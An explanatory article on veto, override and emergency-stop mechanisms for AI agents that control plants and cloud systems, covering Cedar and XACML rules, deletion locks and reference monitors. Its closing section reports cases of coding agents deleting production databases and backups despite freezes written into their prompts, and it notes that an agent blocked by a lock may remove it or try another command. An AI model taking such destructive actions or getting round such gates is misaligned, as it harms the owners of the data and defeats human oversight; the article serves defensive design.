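# Veto and override mechanisms for autonomous agents that control infrastructure

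## Vetoes, overrides and emergency stops in automated control

Veto and override mechanisms let people or other machines stop or change what an automated system does to the equipment it controls. They are used on power grids, in refineries and waterworks, and, as software, on the cloud platforms that run websites and databases. For most of their history they guarded against failed sensors and human mistakes. Some infrastructure operators are now using AI agents as controllers. An agent is software that chooses and issues actions by itself, such as a language model with access to tools, a controller that learned its behaviour by trial and error, or a planning program. Agents can produce commands that nobody foresaw when the plant was designed, so the safeguards between the agent and the equipment matter more.

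### One control loop

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic unit of these systems, the control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity and sends the reading to a controller. The controller calculates a command from the reading and a set point, the value it has to maintain, and sends the command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor registers the change, and the loop repeats, in anything from milliseconds to minutes.

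Take an imaginary water tank that supplies a small town. The tank is 5 metres high with a floor area of 20 square metres, so it holds 100 cubic metres. A pump feeds it through an inlet valve at up to 40 litres per second, and the town draws a steady 20. An agent reads the level and commands the pump's flow so as to keep the water near 3 metres. The level $h$ changes according to

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{q_{in} - q_{out}}{A}$$

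where $q_{in}$ and $q_{out}$ are the flows in and out and $A$ is the floor area. At full flow the level climbs by 1 millimetre per second, and a pump stuck there overflows the tank in about 33 minutes. With the pump off, the level falls at the same rate and the tank is empty in 50 minutes.

The tank also has a high-level protection with its own sensor. If the water reaches 4.5 metres, the protection closes the inlet valve and cuts power to the pump, whatever the agent commands. From that level, the water would take another 500 seconds to reach the brim even at full flow.

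### Four interventions

Suppose that the water stands at 4 metres, but the agent's sensor has stuck at 2, and the agent commands full flow.

A **veto** stops the command just before it takes effect. A gate, which is a component between the agent and the pump, checks each action and can block it. This gate reads a second level sensor, and its rule prohibits flows above 20 litres per second when the water is higher than 3.8 metres, so it blocks the command. The designers must decide beforehand whether the pump then continues at its last permitted flow or stops.

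An **override** replaces the agent's command with another. A second controller, or an operator at the panel, sets the inflow to 20 litres per second instead of the agent's 40. Inflow now matches the town's draw, so the level stays at 4 metres and the taps keep running. Overriding takes more knowledge than vetoing, because the person or program must know that 20 is about right as well as that 40 is too much.

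An **emergency stop** ends normal operation. The inlet valve closes, the pump loses power, and the agent's commands have no effect until operators restart the filling. This puts the tank in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing a particular harm, in this case a flood. The stop can still cause a different harm, because with the valve shut the town will run out of water in a little over an hour.

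A **bypass** disables the protection without acting on the pump. A technician who wants to test the high-level sensor switches the protection off for an hour so that the test does not cut the supply. This does not change anything in the tank, but if the agent commands full flow during that hour, the water rises past 4.5 metres and the valve stays open.

Different trades use "override" and "bypass" inconsistently. Plant staff often say "override" when they switch off a protection, which is a bypass in the sense above. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a widely used method of hazard analysis, say that pilots "bypass" an automatic brake controller when they work the brakes by hand, which in the tank example would be an override. The difference matters in accident reports and permission lists, because permission to choose a different flow is very different from permission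 to switch off the flood protection.

### Layers of control

Most plants contain many control loops, and some loops set the targets, or set points, of others. At the lowest level, a local controller, typically a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller, runs a pump or a valve. Above it, a supervisory system gathers readings from many sites, displays them to operators and sends down new set points. NIST describes one such type of system, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which is used for water and pipelines. Its control centre might poll field devices every 5 or every 60 seconds, but many of those devices also have local programming and can act without waiting for the centre.

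Independent protection is separate from both layers. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, so a fault in the ordinary controls does not disable it. In refineries and chemical works, it is usually a safety instrumented system. The tank's high-level protection is a small version of this.

A veto must check different things depending on whether the agent is in the local or the supervisory layer. An agent in the local layer commands flow in litres per second, while one in the supervisory layer sends a set point for a simple local controller to follow. If a supervisory agent mistakenly raises a tank's set point from 3 metres to 4.9 metres, the local controller will respond correctly with ordinary pump commands. A gate that checks only whether each flow is within the pump's rated range will pass them all, and the tank will fill until the high-level protection trips. A gate that checks set points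 would catch the mistake in the agent's first message.

Cloud platforms have a comparable arrangement. An agent starts servers, changes their settings or deletes a database through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program accepts from another over a network. The API serves as the actuator, and measurements such as processor load serve as the sensor readings. Automatic scaling, which adds servers as traffic grows, is ordinary control. Deployment systems and the staff who watch them provide supervision. Permissions that the agent cannot change and backups under an account that it cannot reach provide independent protection.

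The same four interventions apply to agents that manage servers and databases. A platform vetoes an action when it refuses an agent's call to delete the customer database. It overrides the agent when the agent requests 500 servers and a limiter supplies 50. An emergency stop revokes the agent's credentials and freezes all changes. An administrator creates a bypass by turning off deletion protection for an afternoon's migration.

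NIST notes that an office system can usually tolerate a reboot, whereas in a plant even momentary downtime may be unacceptable and operators schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Stopping is therefore less disruptive in the cloud than in a plant, but there may be less time to do it. The tank floods eight minutes after the alarm, while a deletion can finish in seconds. A stop that arrives after the delete call is too late, and recovery then depends on the backup.

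### Safety, liveness and the cost of refusing

Computer science distinguishes two kinds of requirement on such systems. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the two terms their standard mathematical definitions. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property $P$ as the set of acceptable runs.

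$P$ is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ outside $P$ has some finite beginning $\sigma_i$ that no continuation $\beta$ can rescue:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

"The tank never overflows" is a property of this kind. There is an identifiable moment at which water crosses the brim, and no later good behaviour undoes it. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$, however unpromising, still has some continuation that ends up in $P$:

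$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

"The tank eventually fills to 3 metres" is a liveness property, because however long the pump has stood idle, it might still start. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a sensible requirement for the tank combines the liveness property that it eventually fills with the safety property that it never overflows.

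By these definitions, a gate that has information only about the run so far can refuse any next step that would irreparably violate a safety property. No single step can irreparably violate a liveness property, so the gate has no such step to refuse. An agent can postpone filling the tank forever without issuing a command that should be refused, and a gate that refuses every command also keeps the tank from being filled.

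The software newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties, which is true of a program whose state changes only when the program acts. A physical process changes even without such action, as when a town keeps drawing water while the pump is idle. Engineers also often attach deadlines, which turn a requirement to act into a safety property. "The pump starts within ten minutes of a low-level alarm" is a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because the end of the tenth minute is an identifiable point of failure. A veto cannot prevent that failure, because it occurs if the pump is still off when the time runs out. Either the controller or an override has to start the pump.

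With more dangerous equipment, refusing a command can itself cause an accident. Suppose an agent orders the cooling pump to start on a reactor that generates its own heat. If a gate refuses because the pump is on a list of protected equipment, or because the person who must approve the command has not replied, the reactor goes on heating. Similarly, a relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high, and releases some of the contents before the vessel bursts. A seemingly cautious rule against all gas releases would be disastrous if it held that valve shut. Designers therefore choose each device's failure position separately. The tank's inlet valve should close when it loses power, while the valves that depressurise a gas plant during a fire are normally closed but open if their actuators fail.

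Leveson and Thomas turn this into a checklist. A control action is unsafe if a hazard results from omitting it, providing it, giving it too early, too late or out of order, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. In their worked example of an aircraft's automatic brake, braking during a normal take-off is hazardous, and so is failing to brake after landing, so they insist that an analyst state the context of every unsafe action. Under the same checklist, a veto needs as much analysis as the command it blocks, because omitting that command may also be hazardous. A gate that takes thirty seconds to check a timely command makes it late, and an override that sets the tank's inflow at 10 litres per second leaves the town slowly running out of water.

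### Where AI advises and where it acts

How much this applies to current AI depends on whether a person stands between the software's output and the actuator. In most documented uses on power grids, a person does. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as a source of real-time insights and recommendations for control-room staff. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that US utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that uneven outputs and outputs nobody can audit have held back wider use.

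California's grid operator, CAISO, runs several cooperating agents in production to review outage requests, in which the owner of a generator or power line asks to take it out of service. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* is a 2026 account from OATI, the company that built the system with CAISO. It reports more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and about 40 hours of analysts' time to review each day's outages. The agents now work through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and write a report that flags anomalies. Another agent watches critical outages and raises alerts. Human reviewers see the evidence and keep the final authority, so the agents' output does not open or close any breaker. The account is a supplier's description of its own product.

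The clearest case of AI that acts is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several of its agents directly control acid gas removal. This process strips corrosive gases out of natural gas with a solvent called amine. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a measure of success, and are not language models. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant, tested their reliability, and then connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions still applied. It extended their control in three phases. Yokogawa's early results, from an evaluation that was still under way, show 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam, about 5 per cent less electricity and far fewer manual interventions by operators. Yokogawa did not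 report in the announcement how often the plant's safety functions had to intervene.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, places language models mainly in business networks and other machine learning closer to the equipment. Fadhili fits this pattern to the extent that machine learning other than language models does the work close to its equipment. This division may not last, as Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security monitoring to such operators, and he names no sites. Pendleton, Levite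 and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, also see this shift and expect it to leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time.

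## How rules for protected resources are written

A gate can refuse an agent's command only if somebody has already written rules for which commands to refuse. These rules cover protected resources, which are things such as databases, breakers or valves on which the owner forbids some actions or requires extra approval for them.

### The parts of a rule

A veto rule is a condition over an action, a resource and the current state of the system. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions that the rule covers, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of resources and $\varphi$ a test on the state, then the rule blocks action $a$ on resource $r$ in state $s$ when

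$$a \in \mathcal{A} \;\wedge\; r \in \mathcal{R} \;\wedge\; \varphi(s)$$

Cloud rules usually also name a principal, the person or program that makes the request. Cedar, an open-source rule language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has all of these parts. *AutoCedar* (2026), a paper on generating Cedar rules automatically, gives the general form in one line:

```
effect (principal, action, resource) [when φ1] [unless φ2]
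```

The effect is either `permit` or `forbid`. The brackets after it hold the scope, which narrows the rule to certain principals, actions and resources. The conditions come last, and as Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain, they can refer to attributes of the resource or to a record called `context`, which holds facts about the request such as its time. A rule for deleting production databases, the ones that serve live customers, might look like this:

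```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"DeleteDatabase", resource)
when   { resource.environment == "production" }
unless { context.approvals >= 2 };
```

In English, nobody may delete a production database without two approvals. A rule for starting the pump of the town's water tank fits the same form, with the level in millimetres because Cedar's ordinary numbers are integers:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"StartPump", resource == Pump::"town-tank")
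unless { context.levelMm < 3800 && context.inletValveOpen };
```

A real waterworks would put the same logic in a programmable logic controller. A database may stay in production for years, but the tank's level can change by a millimetre every second, so the pump rule needs a constant supply of fresh readings.

Agents already work under rules of this kind. In March 2026 AWS released a service that checks each tool call an agent makes against rules written in Cedar (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The rules are separate from the agent's code, so security staff can change them without modifying the agent.

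### When rules conflict

Different teams write rules for different reasons, and one request may match several rules with opposite effects. The system then needs a combining algorithm, a fixed procedure that turns the rules' results into one decision.

Most cloud platforms use default deny, so a request fails unless a rule permits it. AWS (2025) calls this an implicit deny and exempts only the account's root user, who has full access from the start. An explicit deny is a rule that prohibits a request, and it overrides any rule that allows it.

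Only an explicit deny is a veto. If an administrator tries to keep an agent from deleting a database by never granting it the permission, AWS's rules let a colleague later attach a policy to the database that allows the agent's session to delete it. Within a single account, that grant can be enough, even if the agent's own policies neither allow nor deny the deletion. An explicit deny would still block the deletion after the colleague's change.

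XACML, an older standard from the industry consortium OASIS, spells out the same preference in an algorithm called deny-overrides. (A successor called ACAL is in draft at OASIS.) XACML's version is longer because it also covers rules that fail to evaluate, for example because an attribute is missing. Such a rule returns "Indeterminate", with a letter for what it might have returned: D for deny, P for permit, or both. Leaving out some combinations of errors, the algorithm runs as follows:

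1. If any rule returns Deny, the result is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if a deny rule has failed and another rule permits the request, the result is Indeterminate{DP}.
3. Otherwise, if a deny rule has failed, the result is Indeterminate{D}.
4. Otherwise, if any rule returns Permit, the result is Permit.
5. If no rule applies at all, the result is NotApplicable.

A broken deny rule therefore prevents a Permit, but the result is "Indeterminate", and a database that receives a delete request must either carry it out or refuse it. OASIS suggests using another algorithm, deny-unless-permit, at the top level of a rule set, where it converts every result except Permit into Deny. It has to be wrapped around deny-overrides and cannot replace it, because deny-unless-permit applied directly to the rules returns Permit as soon as one rule permits, even if a deny rule also applies.

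According to Cedar's documentation, Cedar denies a request if any `forbid` rule is satisfied. If no `forbid` rule is satisfied, it allows the request when at least one `permit` rule is satisfied and denies it otherwise. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error when evaluated.

### One request, three rules

An imaginary online shop has three rules about its databases, written by three teams.

- **Rule 1** permits the operations team's agents to do anything to databases in the shop's project.
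- **Rule 2** permits anyone to delete a database that has had no queries for 30 days.
- **Rule 3** is the `forbid` rule above, which protects production databases unless two people have approved.

One of the operations agents, looking for savings, asks to delete `orders-archive`. The database belongs to the shop's project, and its environment is "production". Nobody has queried it for 41 days because the accountants use it once a quarter, and nobody has approved the deletion.

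Cedar first compares the request with each rule's scope and then evaluates the conditions. Rule 1 is satisfied because the agent is in the right team, the database is in the right project, and the rule has no further conditions. Rule 2 covers the action, and 41 is more than 30, so it is satisfied too. Rule 3 covers the action, its `when` condition is true, and its `unless` condition is false because 0 is less than 2, so it is also satisfied. Two rules permit the deletion and one forbids it. The answer is Deny, because one satisfied `forbid` rule overrides any number of `permit` rules.

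Now suppose that whoever created the database forgot to fill in its environment. Rules 1 and 2 are satisfied as before, but rule 3 ends in an error. The outcome then depends entirely on the combining algorithm:

| Algorithm | Environment is "production" | Environment is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Deny | Allow |
| XACML deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate |
| XACML deny-overrides inside deny-unless-permit | Deny | Deny |
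| XACML permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit |
| XACML first-applicable, rules in the order above | Permit | Permit |

The last row shows the method many firewalls use, in which the first matching rule decides. Rule 1 comes first, so the agent deletes the archive in both cases. Moving rule 3 to the top would prevent the deletion in the left-hand column's case, so the order of the rules affects safety under this method.

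### What the proofs about Cedar cover

Cedar's developers at AWS modelled the language in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and proved seven properties of it (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). Four concern decisions: a satisfied `forbid` always means denial, a request that no `permit` covers is denied, every allowed request satisfies at least one `permit`, and the order of the rules does not affect the decision. The other three are that Cedar can safely ignore rules irrelevant to a request, that its functions always finish, and that a rule that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error. The validator checks rules against a schema, which lists the attributes of each kind of resource, and its guarantee holds for requests that conform to the schema.

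The proofs apply to the model, which has 1,673 lines. The production code, written in Rust, has nearly ten times as many, and the team tests it against the model with millions of random inputs a day. Trying to prove the validator correct exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed another 21 in various parts of the system. This is unusually strong evidence of correctness for access-control software, but it doesn't prove that the production code is correct.

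The theorem about `forbid` applies only to satisfied rules. In the right-hand column of the table, rule 3 ends in an error, so Cedar allows the deletion without violating any of the seven properties.

Cedar's design also lets a program analyse the rules by translating them into logical formulas and using a solver to check, for example, whether two rule sets ever give different answers. In one example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an online shop has one rule that permits an agent to refund "gold" customers less than $100 and another that forbids refunds under $500 to the same customers. The analysis finds that the permission can never take effect. In a plant, a mistake like this would permanently block safe actions (a false veto).

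In another example, a rule permits bulk discounts unless the product is a limited edition. An editor adds a second condition to the `unless` clause, that the order must also exceed 200 units. This narrows the exception, although the edit looks stricter, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive. Such comparisons are very useful when many people edit the rules, but they don't check whether somebody labelled `orders-archive` correctly.

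### Deletion locks and protection tags

Besides general rules, cloud platforms let owners mark individual resources. A deletion lock prevents the platform from deleting a resource until someone removes the lock. A protection tag is a label, such as `protected = true`, that has no effect until a rule refers to it. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a rule for permanently shutting down a server, with the decision based on the server's protection tags, owner, traffic and place in the network. Approval covers only that server for a limited time, and may require another traffic check just before the shutdown.

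How well a deletion lock protects a resource depends on who can remove it. On Amazon's managed database service, deletion protection is an ordinary setting, so an agent with permission to modify and delete a database can switch the protection off and then delete the database. On Microsoft's Azure platform, the Owner and User Access Administrator roles can remove a lock, but a Contributor, who can change or delete most resources, cannot. The strictest common form is the compliance mode of Amazon's file storage, S3, in which not even the root user can delete a locked version of a file before its retention period ends. This protects against a compromised administrator as well as an agent's error, but the owner must pay to store the file until the period ends, even if it was stored by mistake.

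Tags are easier to defeat, since many people and scripts need to edit them for accounting. The rule set should therefore protect the mark as well as the resource:

```
forbid (principal in Team::"agents",
        action in [Action::"RemoveLock", Action::"EditTags"], resource);
```

Without this rule, an agent that hits a lock can bypass it as one more step towards finishing its task.

A lock also has a limited scope. An Azure lock on a storage account prevents deletion of the account, but not of the files inside it.

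### Permissives, interlocks and cause-and-effect matrices

Plant engineers write the same kind of rule as permissives and interlocks. A **permissive** is a condition that must hold before a machine may start. The tank's pump has two, a level below 3.8 metres and an open inlet valve, and the controller ignores a start command unless both are true. A permissive has no effect after the machine starts. An **interlock** continues to apply while the machine runs. If the inlet valve closes while the pump is running, the interlock stops the pump before pumping against the closed valve damages it. Many plants call both kinds interlocks.

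A cloud deletion rule works like a permissive, because the platform checks it once, when the request arrives. This is enough for a deletion that takes a second, but much less adequate for a data migration that runs all night, because the conditions that justified starting it may change before it finishes.

A larger plant has hundreds of these conditions, and engineers collect them in a cause-and-effect matrix. Each row is a cause, usually a sensor reading, each column is an effect on the equipment, and a cross means that the cause triggers the effect. The tank would need only a small one:

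| Cause | Refuse pump start | Stop pump | Close inlet valve | Sound alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at or above 3.8 m | X | | | |
| Level at or above 4.5 m | X | X | X | X |
| Inlet valve not open | X | X | | X |

Any cross in a column triggers the effect, so the "Refuse pump start" column works like a list of Cedar's `forbid` rules. The other columns command the equipment, which Cedar cannot do. It can refuse an agent's request to start the pump, but it cannot stop a pump that is already running.

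Leaving a cell empty is also a decision. For example, a level of 3.8 metres does not stop a running pump, because at 20 litres per second the pump only replaces what the town draws. An operator who has never programmed a controller can go through the table and ask why a cell is empty, which is harder with three hundred separate rules in a file.

Logically, a list of permissives and a list of prohibitions are interchangeable. If a start requires $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

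$$\text{start refused} = \neg(p_1 \wedge p_2) = \neg p_1 \vee \neg p_2$$

A permissive that lets a pump run only when the level is below 3.8 metres is equivalent to a prohibition that stops it from running at 3.8 metres or more, as long as each condition is known to be true or false. If the level sensor fails, the permissive keeps the pump off because no reading shows that the level is below 3.8 metres. The prohibition does not apply without a reading of 3.8 metres or more, so the pump starts.

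### Missing and stale inputs

Cedar's designers chose to skip rules with errors rather than deny a request whenever any rule fails. They explain in the documentation that, under the alternative, an application that works well with 100 rules could suddenly refuse every request because the 101st contains a mistake. The engine reports the errors along with its decision, and an application can act on them. The designers debated other modes, according to a comment in Cedar's source code, but skipping is the only one available.

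For a photo-sharing site this is reasonable. For deleting databases it is a bad default, and for starting a cooling pump it may be a good one. The choice depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability, without the missing reading, that the action would do harm, $C_h$ the cost of that harm, and $C_r$ the cost of refusing an action that was in fact safe. Refusing is better when $p\,C_h > (1-p)\,C_r$, which is the same as

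$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_h + C_r}$$

A single default for uncertain cases, whether to allow or refuse an action, will be wrong for some resources. If destroying a live database costs $1 million and keeping an unwanted one for another day costs $100, the rule should refuse a deletion when there is more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the database is live. A missing label easily leaves that much doubt. For a reactor's cooling pump, a needless start might cost $100 in wear and electricity, while a failure to start when the reactor is overheating might cost $1 million. The rule should therefore refuse a start only if it is more than 99.99 per cent likely to be needless.

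The author of a Cedar rule can build the cautious default into the rule. This version of rule 3 forbids deletion unless the database carries a positive mark that it is disposable:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"DeleteDatabase", resource)
unless { resource has disposable && resource.disposable };
```

If the mark is missing, `resource has disposable` is false, no error occurs, and the prohibition still applies. The validator helps by requiring a rule to check that an optional attribute exists before using it. But it would also accept a rule that forbids deletion `when { resource has protected && resource.protected }`, which would leave every unlabelled database open to deletion.

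If the tank's level is unknown, the controller can run the pump at 20 litres per second to match the town's draw while someone goes to check. This is better than starting the pump at full flow or leaving it off. A rule that can only permit or forbid an action cannot express this kind of override.

Old readings are more dangerous than missing ones because they look normal. A rule should state a maximum age for its inputs, based on how fast the quantity can change. In the tank, a ten-second-old reading is off by at most a centimetre, but a ten-minute-old reading could be off by 60 centimetres, most of the distance between the 3.8-metre limit and the flood protection. Checking the age would not catch the stuck sensor from the earlier example, which would keep sending 2 metres with a fresh timestamp, so detecting that fault requires a second sensor.

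Some designs respond to poor information by demanding more approval. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, a proposal for having a panel of AI agents vote on risky changes, give each proposed change a risk score between 0 and 1:

$$R = 1 - (1 - R_{base})(1 - \eta U)$$

$R_{base}$ reflects how much the change affects and whether anyone can undo it. $U$ rises when the evidence is sparse, stale or incomplete, and $\eta$ sets how strongly $U$ raises the score. If $R_{base} = 0.4$, $\eta = 0.8$ and $U$ is half its maximum, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.64, and the change needs stronger support. Many actions in a plant cannot wait a few seconds for the panel, so this method does not suit them.

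### A deletion that passes every check

He and Yu motivate their proposal with an invented but plausible case. An agent must keep a database's disks less than 80 per cent full. After a storage alert, it finds that the volume holding the backups is at 95 per cent and concludes that old backups can be deleted. The volume includes a directory called `/backups/active/`, which holds the restore points, the copies staff would use to rebuild the production database after a failure. The agent wrongly takes "active" to mean backups still being compiled, and runs a shell command that deletes everything in the directory.

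An agent may have permission to run a command that is syntactically correct and matches the patterns the platform allows, but deletes a database's only restore points. The database keeps working, so people may not notice the loss until a disk fails.

He and Yu conclude that fixed rules cannot catch errors of meaning. They built 500 scenarios about cloud systems and wrote a set of conventional rules, such as one against deleting a storage volume that has no backup tag. On the test scenarios, the rules approved 34.7 per cent of the unsafe changes and refused 2.1 per cent of the safe ones. But He and Yu wrote both the scenarios and the rules, and the rules could use only the structured request and its metadata. The result shows how much such rules miss when they depend on the form of a request, but not how a rule with access to the state of the backups would have performed.

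An obvious reply is that the rule should protect the restore points and ignore the wording of the command. Matching text is hopeless in any case, since there are dozens of ways to delete a file and an agent that finds one blocked may well try another. A rule about the resource could look like this, where `RemovesData` is a group of all operations that can destroy data:

```
forbid (principal, action in Action::"RemovesData",
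        resource in Volume::"backup-db-vol-01")
unless { context has restorePointsLeft && context.restorePointsLeft >= 2 };
```

The agent's beliefs about the word "active" would not matter. The reply is right about what to protect, but a better rule alone is not enough to protect it.

The gate has to detect that the command touches the volume. The agent in the example asked Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines, to run a shell command in a container. Kubernetes' permissions treat the group of containers as the resource in that request, and the backup directory appears only in the command's text, so the rule above would never match. One solution is to deny agents a shell and make them use structured operations. He and Yu do this elsewhere in the same paper, where agents submit a contract that names the target, the operation and the invariants, which are conditions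 that must still hold afterwards.

A rule must also measure the resource it is meant to protect. He and Yu give a sample contract for pruning old backups, with an invariant called "active-restores-exist". Its query counts the cluster's claims to backup storage volumes and requires more than zero. Deleting every file on a volume leaves the claim in place, so the invariant would still hold after the accident that He and Yu describe. In their protocol, the agent that proposes a change also compiles the contract, including its invariants, so an agent that has misunderstood which files matter could write a condition that fails to protect them. The database's owner should write the condition instead, and the number of restore points should come from the backup system's own catalogue. AWS makes the same distinction between sources in its shop example, where the customer's status comes from a signed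 token that the language model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model and needs checking.

A retention lock on the backup files avoids most of these difficulties. The storage system would have blocked the deletion whatever command the agent used, without needing a catalogue, a contract or any interpretation of the agent's reasoning. The reply therefore succeeds for backups, and retention locks are already widely used.

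Locking individual resources works less well when no single resource is irreplaceable. In another of He and Yu's scenarios, an agent takes several machines out of service that together host the only copy of a component the whole cluster needs. Each machine is replaceable, so none would have a lock. A rule could require that one copy always keep running, but someone would have to know about the dependency before the agent started.

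## How a veto is enforced at the point of execution

Rules for protected resources are enforced only when some component refuses the commands they forbid. Many people who work with AI agents skip that component and write the rule into the agent's prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do. An instruction such as "never delete anything in production" makes a deletion less likely, but the model's next command also depends on the task, the files it has opened and the error messages it has received. If the model produces a delete command anyway, nothing stops it from running. A gate outside the agent is a veto because it refuses the command regardless of the text that led to it.

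Small probabilities add up over a long deployment. Suppose that an agent ignores an instruction with probability $\varepsilon$ each time a forbidden command would help with its task. If these occasions are independent, the probability of at least one breach in $n$ of them is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of breaching a prompt instruction on each occasion, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 occasions is 63 per cent. A gate that blocks forbidden commands can fail too, for example because somebody forgot a label, but engineers can look for such mistakes in its rules and fix them. Prompt instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that seldom tries forbidden commands wastes less time on refusals.

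### Conditions for a gate

In computer security, a gate that checks every access is called a reference monitor. James Anderson set three conditions for one in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder developed the first condition in 1975 under the name "complete mediation". *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) builds on both works in a method for finding out who can cause an action.

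Every action must pass through the gate. In the water tank example, a gate between the agent and the pump is useless if the agent can also send commands over the network straight to the pump's controller. Cloud platforms usually let users delete a resource through a web dashboard, a command-line tool or an API, so a gate on only one of them leaves the others open.

The agent must also be unable to alter the gate's program, the gate's rules, or the data the gate relies on, such as protection tags.

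Finally, the gate must be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. Cedar is unusually easy to check because it has a small, machine-checked model. A second language model that classifies each command as safe or unsafe cannot be checked this thoroughly, because nobody can predict how it will respond to every command. It may catch errors that fixed rules miss, but it should work alongside a simpler gate.

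### Agents that deleted production resources

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented any change to production. The freeze evidently consisted of instructions to the agent, including, by SaaStr's count, eleven warnings in capital letters.

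The deletion was possible because the agent had direct access to the production database while it was developing the application. SaaStr's team had not realised that the preview, development and live versions all used the same database. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, a change that heise online's *Artificial intelligence* described as in beta testing soon after the incident. According to *Production Databases*, in Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, and support staff can restore a removed database for seven days. The agent can still cause data loss indirectly, because when the user publishes the application, any columns or tables that the agent has deleted from the development database are also deleted from the production database. This loss therefore cannot happen until a person publishes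 the application, and the data is protected only if that person reads the list of changes first.

The second case, a December 2025 outage of Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their spending, is disputed. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role, not AI. It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that a second outage described in the newspaper's report never happened. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

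Amazon does not say in its statement whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. Whether it did matters less for the design of a gate than the role. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, which is a good reason to put the veto in the permissions, where it applies to every tool and person.

Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026) gives the most detailed first-hand account. Grigorev runs an online course platform and managed its servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of the resources it controls. In February 2026, Grigorev asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a second website to the same setup, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the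 two sites separate.

Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing servers as absent and began to create new ones. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then said that running `terraform destroy` would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That command deletes everything listed in the state file, which now included the production system. It removed the network, the load balancers, the automatic backups and the database, with two and a half years of students' homework. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his own console and restored it a day later.

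The agent could do this because Grigorev had let it run Terraform commands without his approving each one, using credentials that covered production. He no longer lets the agent run commands or write files, and he reads every plan and carries out every deletion himself. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, kept backups outside Terraform's control, and set up a nightly test that restores the latest backup and queries it. He points out that a command can still turn off deletion protection. But the protection would have stopped this deletion, because AWS rejects requests to delete a protected database regardless of which state file they came from.

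In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company that used the hosting platform Railway. It deleted the database and its backups with one API call in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the event on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The "confession" was a list of the safety rules the agent had broken, which it produced when asked to explain itself. A model's explanation after the event is poor evidence of why it acted, but the list suggests that having the rules in its prompt was not enough to prevent the deletion.

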